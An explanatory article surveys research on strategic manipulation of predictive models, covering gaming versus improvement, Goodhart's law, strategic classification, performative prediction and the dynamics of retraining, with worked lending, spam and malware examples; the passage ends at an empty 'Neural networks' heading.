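# Strategic manipulation of inputs to predictive models that their subjects know

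## People and firms that know the model judging them

Strategic manipulation of a predictive model means changing its inputs to get a prediction more favourable to the person or firm behind them. It arises wherever someone acts on a model's predictions and the people affected know, or can find out, what raises or lowers them. Lenders, insurers, universities, email providers and antivirus firms have to deal with it. Economists and computer scientists mostly analyse it as a game in which one side chooses a model, the other responds to it, and both have something to lose.

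A lender might fit a model to the records of past borrowers and use it to estimate from a new applicant's credit file whether she will repay. If having more open accounts raises the estimate and the applicant knows this, she may open two credit cards she does not need, wait a few months, and then apply. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025), a review of research on such behaviour, uses almost the same example.

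Security firms sell detectors for malware, which is software meant to steal or do damage. A detector classifies files as malicious or benign by measurable traits, such as the system functions a program calls. A malware writer can evade it without knowing how it works inside. He can get a copy, test his file on it, and keep altering a few traits and retesting until the detector classifies the file as benign.

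The lender and the security firm are *deployers*, meaning that each trains a model and acts on its predictions. The applicant and the malware author are *subjects*, who gain if the model makes a particular prediction about their case. An *input* (usually called a "feature" in the technical literature) is a recorded fact about a subject that the model uses. The *label* is the true outcome the model is meant to predict, which is repayment for the lender and maliciousness for the security firm. Subjects usually have to give up money or time, or take a risk, to change an input, and this is called the *manipulation cost*. For the applicant it consists of card fees and some months of waiting, and for the malware author it consists of hours of programming and the risk of breaking his program. That risk can rule out a change altogether. Vorobeychik notes in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine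 Learning* (2023) that a malware designer may be unable to change traits that the malicious part of the code depends on.

Whether the deployer should mind depends on what happens to the label. *Gaming* means changing an input without changing the label, while *improvement* means changing an input in a way that also changes the label for the better. The two new cards are gaming, because they leave the applicant exactly as likely to repay as before. If she had paid down her debts instead, her score might have risen just as much, and she would also have become a safer borrower. Past records do not show which inputs cause repayment, because an input can correlate with repayment for years without helping to cause it. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, proved that any procedure for designing classifiers that encourage improvement has to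 solve a causal inference problem. The malware author has little opportunity for improvement, because removing the part that steals passwords would make his file benign but defeat his purpose in distributing it.

The two cases also differ in who responds. Developers of harmless software have no reason to disguise it, so only malicious files change. Loan applicants all want approval, whether or not they would repay, and a creditworthy person with few accounts has as much reason to open another as anyone else. Vorobeychik nonetheless argues that the two problems are mathematically almost identical, and that the research traditions differ mainly in their convention for writing down the manipulation cost.

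### The assumption that subjects break

Supervised learning fits a model to examples whose labels the deployer already knows. The deployer picks the model with the smallest average error on those examples, checks it on further examples held back from training, and takes the result as a forecast of how well the model will do in use. The forecast is only good if new cases come from the same probability distribution as the old ones, with the same mix of inputs and the same relation between inputs and labels. In symbols, there is one fixed distribution $D$ over pairs of inputs $x$ and labels $y$, and the deployer looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the expected loss

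$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\ell(x,y;\theta).$$

*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) and *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) both drop the assumption that the deployer's choices have no effect on $D$. *Strategic Classification* gives the example of school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school, but books are cheap, and parents who know that the number matters can buy books that nobody reads.

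In an invented example, a lender has 1,000 applicants, of whom 400 have many accounts and 600 have few. In the lender's records, 90% of people with many accounts repaid and 40% of people with few did, so the lender approves only applicants with many accounts. Now 100 of the applicants with few accounts open new ones. They are typical of the group they came from, so 40 of them will repay. The lender approves 500 people, of whom 360 + 40 = 400 repay. The actual repayment rate is 80% instead of the predicted 90%, although nobody's prospects have changed. If the 100 had instead improved enough that 90 of them repaid, 450 of the 500 would repay, as predicted. *Model integrity* is the degree to which a deployed model's predictions still match the true labels. In this example, gaming lowers it but improvement does not.

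Malware authors violate the assumption only for malicious files. Benign files stay much the same, while malicious ones shift towards whatever combination of traits the detector lets through. Because most files are benign, the detector's overall accuracy can look respectable even as it misses more and more malicious files.

### Changed outcomes and two kinds of drift

Deploying a model can also change the outcome it predicts, even if nobody manipulates the inputs. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) describes a bank that judges an applicant risky and therefore charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default because the loan is harder to repay. A refusal can do similar harm, for instance to someone who needed the loan to replace a more expensive debt and will have weaker finances the next time she applies. The applicant with the new cards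 only looks safer, whereas the lender's high interest rate actually makes a borrower riskier.

Acting on a prediction can make it more or less accurate. When a bank charges a high interest rate because it predicts default, the rate makes default more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review by Fybish and Susnjak (2025), gives the opposite example of a hospital that predicts a patient's readmission and then steps in to prevent it, which makes the forecast false. Refusals also make the damage harder to measure, because refused applicants never produce a repayment record and the lender's later data cover only approved loans.

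*Ordinary drift* is change in the data that would have happened whatever model the deployer had used. For example, a recession lowers repayment, and a new operating system changes what harmless programs look like. *Strategic drift* is change that subjects cause by responding to the deployed model. Brückner and Scheffer mention card fraudsters who adjust the amounts they charge, and the types of business where they charge them, to avoid setting off the card company's alarms. Fybish and Susnjak similarly distinguish external from internal shifts in data, but their internal shifts include every change a deployed model causes, including the interest-rate effect, which involves no strategy by the borrower.

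Strategic and ordinary drift are easy to confuse in a deployer's records. If a recession had cut repayment among applicants with many accounts from 90% to 80%, the lender in the example would have seen the same repayment rate as it did after the rush for new cards. Similarly, a malware author may rewrite a program because the detector caught the last version or because his victims have bought new phones, and the security firm cannot tell which from the error rate alone.

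### Goodhart's law, the Lucas critique and the formal theory

Economists met this problem well before machine-learning researchers did. In the early 1970s central banks began using monetary targets to steer inflation, and each country tended to pick the measure of the money supply whose link with national income had been most stable. By 1975 many of those links had broken. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that July, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". His own account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes the remark as a throwaway line based on limited observation. The oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 could have disturbed any such relationship, but the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the measures that countries had chosen as targets. Goodhart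 later applied the idea to machine learning. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) studies prediction models that are trained on clean data but whose future subjects manipulate their inputs at a cost.

The American economist Robert Lucas supplied the deeper argument that Goodhart's remark lacked. Forecasters of the time described the economy with equations, estimated the parameters from past data, and used the same equations to compare policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas objected that the parameters reflect decisions by people and firms who do the best they can in the circumstances they expect. A new policy changes their decisions and therefore the parameters, so the old equations cannot be used to predict its effects. This objection is known as the Lucas critique. Lucas granted that the same models forecast well over short periods, helped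 by constant re-estimation. He also attributed some of the drift in their parameters to causes other than people adapting, such as technological change.

In machine learning, formal work on this problem began with spam filtering. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled it as a game in which the spammer makes the easiest changes that get a message through, and the designer then trains the filter against those changes. They pointed out that existing methods for drifting data were inadequate because they let the data change over time but not in response to the classifier. Brückner and Scheffer modelled the designer as a leader who commits to a model knowing that the other side will see it and respond, which economists call a Stackelberg game. They also allowed for goals that conflict without being exact opposites, since a fraudster wants profit and does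 not care about the filter's errors for their own sake. Hardt and colleagues extended the leader-follower game from attackers to ordinary people, such as school applicants. They called this *strategic classification*, the study of classifiers whose subjects change their inputs in response to the classifier. Perdomo and colleagues then generalized this to *performative prediction*, in which deploying a model changes, by any route, the data it is later used on. In their notation, the fixed distribution $D$ becomes $D(\theta)$, which depends on the model's own parameters, and strategic classification is a special case.

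### What would show that responsive subjects do more damage

Much of this literature assumes that gaming does serious harm. Dalvi and colleagues wrote that a classifier's performance can degrade rapidly once an adversary starts learning to defeat it, and Hardt and colleagues wrote that gaming may make performance deteriorate sharply. Both groups were motivating a theory, and neither made the stronger claim that a model loses accuracy faster when its subjects respond to it than under ordinary drift, when its surroundings change for unrelated reasons.

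Manipulation could plausibly harm a model's predictions more than a recession does, because a recession may mostly change inputs that carry little weight, while a subject who knows the model targets the inputs that carry the most. But there are reasons to doubt this. Manipulation takes money and skill, and Podimata observes that subjects seldom have full information about the rule they face. Some of their responses also improve the outcome being predicted, not just the inputs. Lucas expected people to adapt slowly to a changing economy in most cases.

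The cleanest test for manipulation would run the same model in two similar populations, using it to decide cases in one and only to record scores, in secret, in the other. A faster loss of accuracy where the model decides cases would suggest manipulation, once the analyst had accounted for the effects of the decisions themselves. Deployers rarely run such trials. Goodhart's observation about monetary targets suggests checking instead whether, under the same outside shocks, the inputs a model relies on lose their connection with the label sooner than comparable inputs it ignores. A drop in accuracy soon after the deployer published the rule would also be evidence of manipulation, as would a cluster of cases just past a cutoff without a matching rise in true quality.

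The claim that models lose accuracy because subjects who know them manipulate their inputs would be weaker if secret models lost accuracy as quickly as public ones, or if the losses followed recessions and software releases rather than disclosure. It would also be weaker if subjects changed their inputs too rarely or too little to matter. Simulations are weaker evidence here than field data. A researcher who programs every subject to find the most profitable change assumes the response, so the simulation shows that manipulation could reduce accuracy but not how often it does.

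Whether manipulation degrades a model faster than ordinary drift also depends on the period measured. Subjects facing a fixed rule may all respond within months and then have nothing further to gain, while ordinary drift continues for years. A model could therefore lose more accuracy to manipulation in its first year but more to drift over ten years. Retraining interrupts both processes, so a fair comparison has to use models that their deployers did not retrain over the same period.

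## How a subject decides which inputs to change

Someone who wants a better prediction has to work out which changes to her inputs would get it, and whether they are worth the trouble. Hardt and colleagues wrote this decision down as a game with two moves, and much of the later work on strategic classification starts from their version. The deployer moves first and publishes a classifier $f$, which gives +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) for every possible set of inputs. A subject whose inputs are $x$ then picks the inputs $x'$ that maximise

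$$f(x') - c(x, x'),$$

where $c(x, x')$ is the manipulation cost of getting from $x$ to $x'$. Economists call this choice her *best response*, the change of inputs that gives her the largest gain after costs. Going from rejection to acceptance raises $f$ by 2, so she will pay anything less than 2 for it. If the classifier already accepts her, she changes nothing. If it rejects her, she looks for the cheapest inputs that it would accept and moves there, unless the move costs 2 or more.

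$\Delta(x)$ denotes the inputs the subject ends up with, and $h(x)$ denotes her true label. The deployer's payoff is the probability that $f(\Delta(x)) = h(x)$. The label depends only on her original inputs, so every change she makes in this setup is gaming, and the deployer has to recover the label from inputs that subjects have already altered.

The deployer chooses a classifier before the subject responds, so the deployer can predict the response and should compare classifiers by their accuracy after subjects have changed their inputs. Hardt and colleagues call the highest such accuracy that any classifier can reach the *strategic maximum*.

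### A lender with a cut-off

Suppose a lender has 200 applicants, one at each whole-number credit score from 500 to 699. Those at 600 or above will repay, and the rest will default. Each applicant gains 1 from approval and loses 0.02 for each point they fake. Applicants who would exactly break even still fake their scores, so each will fake at most 50 points to get approved.

Past records tell the lender to put the cut-off at 600. Once it publishes that number, everyone from 550 up can reach it, and the 50 applicants between 550 and 599 get loans on which they will default. A cut-off of 650 solves the problem completely. An applicant at 600 can just afford the 50 points she needs, whereas an applicant at 599 would have to pay 1.02 for something worth 1. The lender approves exactly the 100 people who will repay, though half of them have had to pay to look better than they are. (Hardt and colleagues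 assume that a subject who would only break even stays put. Under their rule a cut-off of 649 gives the same result.)

Now suppose there are two applicants at every score, and one of each pair can fake points at 0.01 each instead of 0.02, perhaps because she knows someone who understands how the credit bureau calculates the score. It is worth her while to fake up to 100 points. The lender needs a cut-off of 650 to sort the applicants who fake at 0.02 a point and 700 to sort those who fake at 0.01, but it can set only one cut-off.

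| Cut-off | Approved but will default | Refused but would repay | Mistakes among 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| 650 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 675 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 700 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

With a cut-off anywhere from 650 to 700, the lender makes 50 mistakes, and moving the cut-off within that range only changes how many are bad loans and how many are lost customers. Any cut-off outside the range does worse. A more elaborate rule based on the score would not eliminate the mistakes either. A good borrower with a true score of 600 who pays 0.02 a point can get as far as 650. A defaulter with a true score of 599 who pays 0.01 a point can reach every score that she can, so any rule that lets her get a loan also lets the defaulter get one. If the cut-off is 650, the lender sees 150 applicants who have faked their way to exactly that score, and it cannot tell from the score which 50 will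 default.

### Muddled information

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models this loss in general terms. Each person in the model has a *natural action*, which is what she would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from it, and a *gaming ability*, which determines how easily she can go beyond it. Observers see one number that mixes the two. As the stakes rise, or as the number becomes easier to manipulate, observers learn more from it about people's gaming ability and less about their natural actions.

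The same two economists give a simpler version with a linear rule in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019). The deployer wants to match a decision $y$, such as the size of a loan, to each person's natural action $\eta$. It sees only the manipulated input $x$ and sets $y = \beta x + \beta_0$. People respond by choosing

$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is the person's gaming ability and $m$ measures how manipulable the input is for everybody. The more weight $\beta$ the deployer puts on the input, the more people inflate it.

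If everyone has the same $\gamma$, everyone's input rises by the same amount. The deployer can subtract that amount and recover $\eta$ exactly, much as the lender did by raising its cut-off from 600 to 650. If $\gamma$ differs between people, the deployer can subtract the average inflation but not each person's deviation from it. Suppose $m = 1$, and $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are uncorrelated and both have variance 1. The input then explains a share $1/(1+\beta^2)$ of the variation in $\eta$. That share is 100% at $\beta = 0$, when the deployer ignores the input, 80% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 50% at $\beta = 1$.

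Ignoring this can make predictions much less accurate. In the same example, the deployer's expected squared error, with the best choice of $\beta_0$, is $(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4$. The rule $\beta = 1$ would be perfect if nobody manipulated, but its error here is 1, the same as ignoring the data and giving everyone the average. Frankel and Kartik calculate that the best weight is about 0.59, which reduces the error to 0.29. A deployer that keeps refitting its rule to the latest behaviour until nothing changes arrives at about 0.68, with an error of 0.32. To stay at 0.59, the deployer has to resist refitting, because a regression on the data it receives at that weight would give a weight of about 0.74. If it switched to that weight, people would manipulate more and the data would get worse.

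The average amount of gaming is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model should lose when its subjects learn to game it, because a deployer that anticipates the average can correct for it. Frankel and Kartik instead measure exposure to manipulation by $k = m\sigma_\gamma/\sigma_\eta$, where $\sigma_\gamma$ is the spread of gaming ability and $\sigma_\eta$ is the spread of the trait the deployer wants to know. If everyone games heavily and equally, $k$ is zero. A deployer that fails to anticipate the gaming will still make mistakes, as the lender with its cut-off at 600 did, but it can correct them.

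### Choosing among several inputs

Most models use many inputs, and a subject has to decide how to divide her efforts among them. With a linear score $\beta^\top x$, where $\beta$ is now a list of weights, and a cost that grows with the square of the change, she maximises

$$\beta^\top x' - \tfrac{1}{2}(x'-x)^\top C\,(x'-x).$$

The matrix $C$ records how costly each input is to move. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\beta = C(x'-x)$, and therefore

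$$x' = x + C^{-1}\beta.$$

A subject changes each input in proportion to its weight and in inverse proportion to its difficulty, provided that changing one input does not make another easier or harder to change. Suppose a lender's model gives a weight of 3 to an applicant's payment history, which has a difficulty of 6, and a weight of 1 to her number of accounts, which has a difficulty of 0.5. She improves her payment history by 3/6 = 0.5 and adds 1/0.5 = 2 accounts. These changes falsely raise her score by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 points and 1 × 2 = 2 points, so the number of accounts distorts the score more, even though it has a third of the weight. The inputs most at risk are those with a large squared weight relative to their difficulty.

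Off-diagonal entries in $C$ describe how changing one input makes another easier or harder to change. For example, someone who makes more phone calls to impress a lender will probably also increase her total talk time. She may therefore change an input that the model gives no weight, which makes it harder to detect gaming by comparing the inputs a model uses with those it ignores.

Under a cut-off, only people within reach of it manipulate their inputs, but under a linear score with quadratic costs everyone does so a little, because the first small change has almost no cost and every point brings some benefit. If the deployer doubles all its weights, subjects double their changes and the false gain in their scores quadruples.

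*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) uses linear rules and quadratic costs of this kind, but gives each individual her own cost matrix. It estimates these costs in a field experiment in Kenya. Individual matrices reintroduce the muddling, because two people with the same original inputs but different costs end up with different scores, and the deployer cannot tell whether the gap reflects their merits or their skill at gaming.

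### When manipulation helps prediction

Gaming can also make a model more accurate. Suppose every applicant has a recorded score of 600 and half of them will repay, so the score is useless to the lender. Raising the score costs 0.01 a point for those who will repay and 0.02 for those who will default, and a loan is worth 1 to each applicant. If the lender announces a cut-off of 675, those who will repay spend 0.75 to reach it, while those who will default would have to spend 1.50 and so stay at 600. The lender now classifies everyone correctly, because the cut-off led only those who will repay to raise their scores. Any cut-off above 650 and up to 700 would work.

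The economist Michael Spence analysed signals of this kind in 1973. They work if the people the deployer wants to select find it easier than others do to take the action it rewards. Frankel and Kartik point out that a deployer can then tell everybody apart even though everybody is behaving strategically. Björkegren and colleagues found in simulations that manipulation improved predictions under certain assumptions about how hard inputs are to manipulate. They suggest that a deployer may want to use some inputs precisely because the people it wants to select can manipulate them. In Frankel and Kartik's linear model, manipulation never helps, because the unmanipulated input already equals what the deployer wants to know.

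Whether deserving people find gaming easier depends on the setting. Frankel and Kartik expect well-prepared students to be good at studying to the test, since money and educated parents help with both preparation and test-taking. They think it plausible that online sellers who pay for fake reviews tend to have worse products. In both cases, the link between merit and gaming ability is probably too weak to produce the perfect sorting in the example.

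If gaming is common enough, the best rule may not reward higher scores. In *Classification in Equilibrium*, Penn and Patty (2025) consider people who choose whether to take on the private burden of complying with a standard, and a deployer who sees only a noisy signal of their choice. When people can also cheat by partly imitating compliance, which is less of a burden, the most accurate rule may reward only a middle band of scores, or only the scores outside such a band. Even without cheating, a deployer who cares only about accuracy may do best by rewarding low scores. This discourages compliance, and if hardly anyone complies, a deployer who turns nearly everyone down will nearly always be right. This result is more a reason to question accuracy as an objective than a guide to running a lender, and Penn and Patty identify other objectives that rule out such designs.

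### How hard it is to find the best classifier

To choose a classifier as leader, the deployer has to predict the response to every candidate. Hardt and colleagues showed that this is easy for what they call *separable* costs, which have the form

$$c(x,x') = \max\{0,\; c_2(x') - c_1(x)\}.$$

In the simplest case, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the same function, which gives each set of inputs a price that doesn't depend on the subject's original inputs. A family with 50 books that wants to look like a family with 100 pays for the extra 50, but it pays nothing to look like a family with fewer. Subjects can switch for free between two sets of inputs with the same price, so if the deployer accepts only one of them, everyone with the other will switch. The deployer may as well accept every set of inputs above a certain price, so it only has to find that threshold.

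The algorithm chooses a threshold using labelled examples collected before anyone responded. For each possible threshold, it assumes that everyone within 2 of the threshold will change their inputs to get over it, counts how many examples it would then misclassify, and keeps the threshold with the fewest mistakes. With a manageable number of examples and amount of computing time, the result can come as close to the strategic maximum as the deployer likes. This holds even when the true labels follow a pattern too complex for any efficient algorithm to learn in the ordinary way, because the subjects' changes remove the fine detail that makes such patterns hard to learn.

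The strategic maximum may still be low. If the price of a family's library is only weakly related to how well the child will do at school, even the best price threshold is a bad admissions rule.

Subjects often have several ways of getting accepted and choose the one with the lowest cost. If there are $k$ ways, each with its own separable cost, a version of the algorithm still works, but its running time grows like the number of examples to the power $k$. For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues proved that even approximating the strategic maximum closely is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless a very large class of apparently intractable problems can also be solved efficiently. This remains true if the deployer knows every subject's true label. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves, under a similar assumption about a class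 of local-search problems, that no efficient algorithm can always find even a local optimum, which is a classifier that no small change would improve. These results concern the worst cases, and a lender's problem may be much easier.

Hardt and colleagues also tested their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They used 15 inputs and treated a spammer's cost mainly as lost revenue, since a message is worth less to him without its link, while adding words costs him very little. They compared their classifier with a linear support vector machine, a standard method that separates spam from other reviews with a straight boundary. Their classifier was more accurate after even a small amount of gaming, and remained so when they trained it on a somewhat wrong cost function. But they used a formula to simulate the spammers' changes, so the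 experiment is evidence only that the algorithm tolerates errors in the cost function.

### Manipulation graphs

A smooth cost function makes little sense for yes-or-no inputs, such as whether a program calls a certain system function or whether a student retakes an exam. Some researchers instead describe manipulation with a graph. Each node is a possible set of inputs, and an edge from one node to another means that a subject can and would make that change to get accepted. A rejected subject moves along an edge to a node that the classifier accepts, if there is one. For a malware author, the missing edges matter most, because they represent changes that would break the program.

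If all that matters is whether each change is worth making, a cost function can be reduced to a graph whose edges are the worthwhile changes. Hardt and colleagues used this simplification in their hardness proof, where acceptance is worth 2 and every change costs either 1.5 or 2.5, so only the changes that cost 1.5 are worth making. Because the graph omits the amounts, it can't be used to calculate how much gaming costs the people who do it, or how many more would do it if the loan were larger.

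Subjects may also differ in which changes they can make, and the deployer may not know what each can do. Shao, Blum and Montasser (2023), in *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation*, give the example of low-income students, who can less easily pay to retake an admissions test. They asked how many mistakes a deployer makes before it finds a classifier that works, if it starts with a list of candidates that includes a perfect one. In ordinary learning, it can discard half of the remaining candidates after each mistake, so with a million candidates it makes about 20 mistakes. Shao and colleagues showed that it can do as well against strategic subjects if each can change her inputs in any direction up to some personal distance, and if the deployer sees her original inputs before it chooses a classifier and her altered inputs afterwards. If the changes subjects can make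 don't follow this pattern, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of candidates, even though the deployer still sees the inputs before and after.

### Whether people respond this way

To make a best response, a subject has to know the classifier, know what each change would cost her, and find the best change among all of them. If every applicant in the lender's example did this, with equal costs and a cut-off of 650, nobody would have a recorded score between 600 and 649, and many would have exactly 650. A real lender would be unlikely to see such a clean gap.

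The lender's best cut-off also depends on how many applicants are willing to fake. Some of the 200 applicants in the earlier example, who all pay 0.02 a point, might never do so, because they do not know the rule or do not want to cheat. A cut-off of 600 then wrongly accepts the applicants between 550 and 599 who fake, while a cut-off of 650 wrongly rejects those between 600 and 649 who do not. If scores and willingness to fake are unrelated, raising the cut-off reduces mistakes only if more than half of the applicants are willing to fake. If only a fifth are, a lender that assumed everyone was would make four times as many mistakes as one that ignored faking.

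When people who respond to a model misjudge its cut-off, their mistakes can help or hurt the lender. An applicant at 560 who thinks the cut-off is 620 when it is really 600 will not try to raise her score, and the lender rightly turns her down. An applicant at 610 who thinks the cut-off is 640 when it is really 650 raises her score by 30 points and is still refused, although she would have repaid. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, replace the assumption that people respond perfectly with one that allows for noise in their responses. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh describe people's behavioural responses as a "double-edged sword" in the title of a paper that combines theory with user studies.

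Some subjects will now ask a chatbot which inputs to change. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) compared the theoretical best response with advice from three OpenAI language models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The study used real datasets to simulate 1,000 people in each of five situations (hiring, loans, law school admission, personal income and public assistance). The language models received a description of the situation but not the decision rule, and recommended how much effort each person should put into each input. In the theoretical version, people knew how the rule responded to small changes around their own inputs and maximised their score minus the cost of effort.

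The researchers decided in advance how far a unit of effort moves each input. In the loan setting, it moves the number of open credit lines four times as far as monthly income. If both inputs have equal weight in the score, a best responder also puts four times as much effort into credit lines, and so moves them 16 times as far. Of these two inputs, only income affected the true label in this simulation, so the theory predicts mostly gaming wherever gaming takes little effort.

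On average, the advice raised people's scores and true qualifications about as much as the theoretical response did in most settings, and GPT-5's advice raised them more in two of the five. This is possible because a best response maximises the score minus a penalty for effort, so advice to work harder can raise a person's score further and still leave them worse off. Of the three models, GPT-5 gave average recommendations closest to the theory, and all three came closer when there were fewer inputs to choose from.

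Individual recommendations fitted the theory less well, varying more from person to person than it predicts and spreading effort more evenly over the inputs. Xie and colleagues conclude that the best-response model is a reasonable approximation for the population as a whole. But the study had no human participants, and its simulated people followed the advice exactly. Xie and colleagues call it an open question how well the model fits reality, and say that existing studies rely on fixed datasets or simulated responses. The Kenyan experiment by Björkegren and colleagues, with 1,557 participants, is an exception.

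People who take advice of this sort would spread their effort more evenly, and some of it would go into inputs such as income or education that also improve the outcome. This weakens the argument that gaming does more damage than ordinary drift, which depends on subjects aiming at the inputs that most affect the prediction.

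## Retraining a model on the behaviour it caused

When a deployed model starts making more mistakes, the usual remedy is to refit it on newer data. Björkegren and colleagues call it the "industry approach" when a firm keeps its rule secret and refits it regularly. Refitting works reasonably well against ordinary drift. A lender that refits during a recession gets a model suited to the recession, and the refit does not change the economy. But if applicants are gaming the model, a refit gives them a new rule to respond to. The lender then judges them with a model fitted to their behaviour under the old rule.

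The lender can't keep the old model unchanged either. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish *covariate shift*, in which only the mix of inputs changes, from *concept shift*, in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. If more people with many accounts applied for loans and repaid as often as earlier applicants with many accounts, the lender's model would stay accurate. Gaming also changes the relation between inputs and outcomes, because some people who now have many accounts are no safer than when they had few.

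### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues asked when this cycle of deploying, collecting and refitting comes to rest, and how good the resulting model is. As before, $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that a deployer meets after deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. The *performative risk* of a model is its expected loss on the data that it causes:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta),$$

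where $z$ stands for a subject's inputs and label together. The parameters appear twice in this formula because they determine both which data arrive and how well the model fits them. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk:

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A *performatively stable* model is the best fit to the data that it causes itself:

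$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A deployer can check whether its model is stable by comparing all the candidates on the data it already has, but to find the optimal model it has to consider how the data would change under each candidate. Refitting a stable model would return the same parameters, so the deployer has no reason to refit, even though another model might do much better once subjects had responded to it. In Frankel and Kartik's linear example, refitting stops at a stable weight of 0.68, while the optimal weight is 0.59. In strategic classification, the optimal model is the one that a deployer would choose as leader of the game if it knew how subjects would respond.

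Perdomo and colleagues assume that the link between $\theta$ and $D(\theta)$ never changes, so deploying the same model in two different years produces the same data. This rules out ordinary drift. Their theory describes only strategic drift and can't be used to tell which kind of drift is faster.

### Refitting step by step

Perdomo and colleagues call the cycle *repeated risk minimisation*. In each round subjects respond fully to the current model, and the deployer then adopts whatever fits the resulting data best:

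$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Suppose a lender publishes an estimate $\theta$ of how many accounts its applicants hold on average, and applicants treat the figure as a target. If the estimate were zero, they would hold 10 on average, and raising the estimate by one leads them to open $\varepsilon$ more on average. The true average is then $10 + \varepsilon\theta$, and a refit sets the new estimate to that number. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a first estimate of 0, successive refits give 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and approach 20. An estimate of 20 is stable because $10 + 0.5 \times 20 = 20$. If the average had jumped to 20 for reasons unconnected with the estimate, one refit would have set the estimate to 20.

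With $\varepsilon = 1.5$, the estimates grow without limit (10, 25, 47.5, 81.25, ...). A stable value still exists at −20, but it is meaningless here, and every refit moves the estimate further from it. Applicants might also react against the figure, which makes $\varepsilon$ negative. At $\varepsilon = -0.5$, the estimates (10, 5, 7.5, 6.25, ...) alternate above and below 6.67 as they converge on it. When $\varepsilon$ is below −1, the swings get wider each round.

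### When refitting settles

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which refitting must converge. It involves three quantities. The *sensitivity* $\varepsilon$ limits how much the data can change when the model changes:

$$W_1\big(D(\theta), D(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

Here $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the average distance one would have to move the cases in one distribution to turn it into the other. The number $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If $\gamma$ is large, a modest change in the data can't move the best fit far. The number $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change, so if $\beta$ is large, a small change in the data can move the best fit a long way.

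If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, refitting converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Changing the deployed parameters by one unit moves the data by at most $\varepsilon$, which moves the next best fit by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. The condition makes this factor less than 1, and each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most this factor. At 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold, while at 0.9 the same reduction can take 66 rounds. With half the squared error as the loss, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ both equal 1 in the example of the accounts, so the theorem requires $\varepsilon$ to be below 1, and refitting in that example stops converging once $\varepsilon$ reaches 1.

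Perdomo and colleagues also showed that none of the conditions can be dropped. For each one, they constructed a problem in which refitting fails without it, though refitting can still succeed in other problems that break the same condition. In a related example, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below ½ and 0 otherwise. Refitting then alternates between 0 and 1 for ever, and no stable model exists.

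Perfect best responses can be just as abrupt. If 50 applicants have a score of 580 and each will fake up to 50 points, a cut-off of 630 leads all of them to fake and a cut-off of 631 leads none of them to. Jagadeesan and colleagues showed that rational subjects with perfect information produce such jumps in the response of a whole population, and noted that real data often lack them. If people's mistakes smooth out the response, it is more reasonable to assume a limit on sensitivity.

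Perdomo and colleagues simulated retraining with records of 18,357 borrowers from a public credit-scoring competition, about 45% of whom had defaulted. The simulated lender fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of ten inputs into a probability of default. Applicants could alter three of the inputs: the share of their available credit in use, their number of open credit lines and their number of property loans. Each applicant changed each of these inputs by $-\varepsilon$ times its weight, which lowered her predicted risk but did not affect whether she defaulted. Refitting converged in a few rounds when $\varepsilon$ was small and diverged when it was large.

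Only one value of $\varepsilon$ in the simulation, 0.01, met the theorem's condition. With the settings that Perdomo and colleagues used, $\gamma$ was about 0.054 and $\beta$ at least 2, so $\varepsilon$ had to be below roughly 0.027. At that limit, an applicant moves an input with a weight of 1 by less than 3% of its standard deviation, which is very little gaming. A procedure that takes one small step towards the best fit in each round also converged for small values of $\varepsilon$, although none of them met the stricter condition of the theorem for that procedure. Retraining may therefore converge in many cases where nobody can prove that it will.

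The simulation also makes the lender's task easier by assuming that every applicant shifts her inputs by the same amount. Most of the accuracy lost between refits came from the model having been fitted to applicants' earlier behaviour.

### Neural networks

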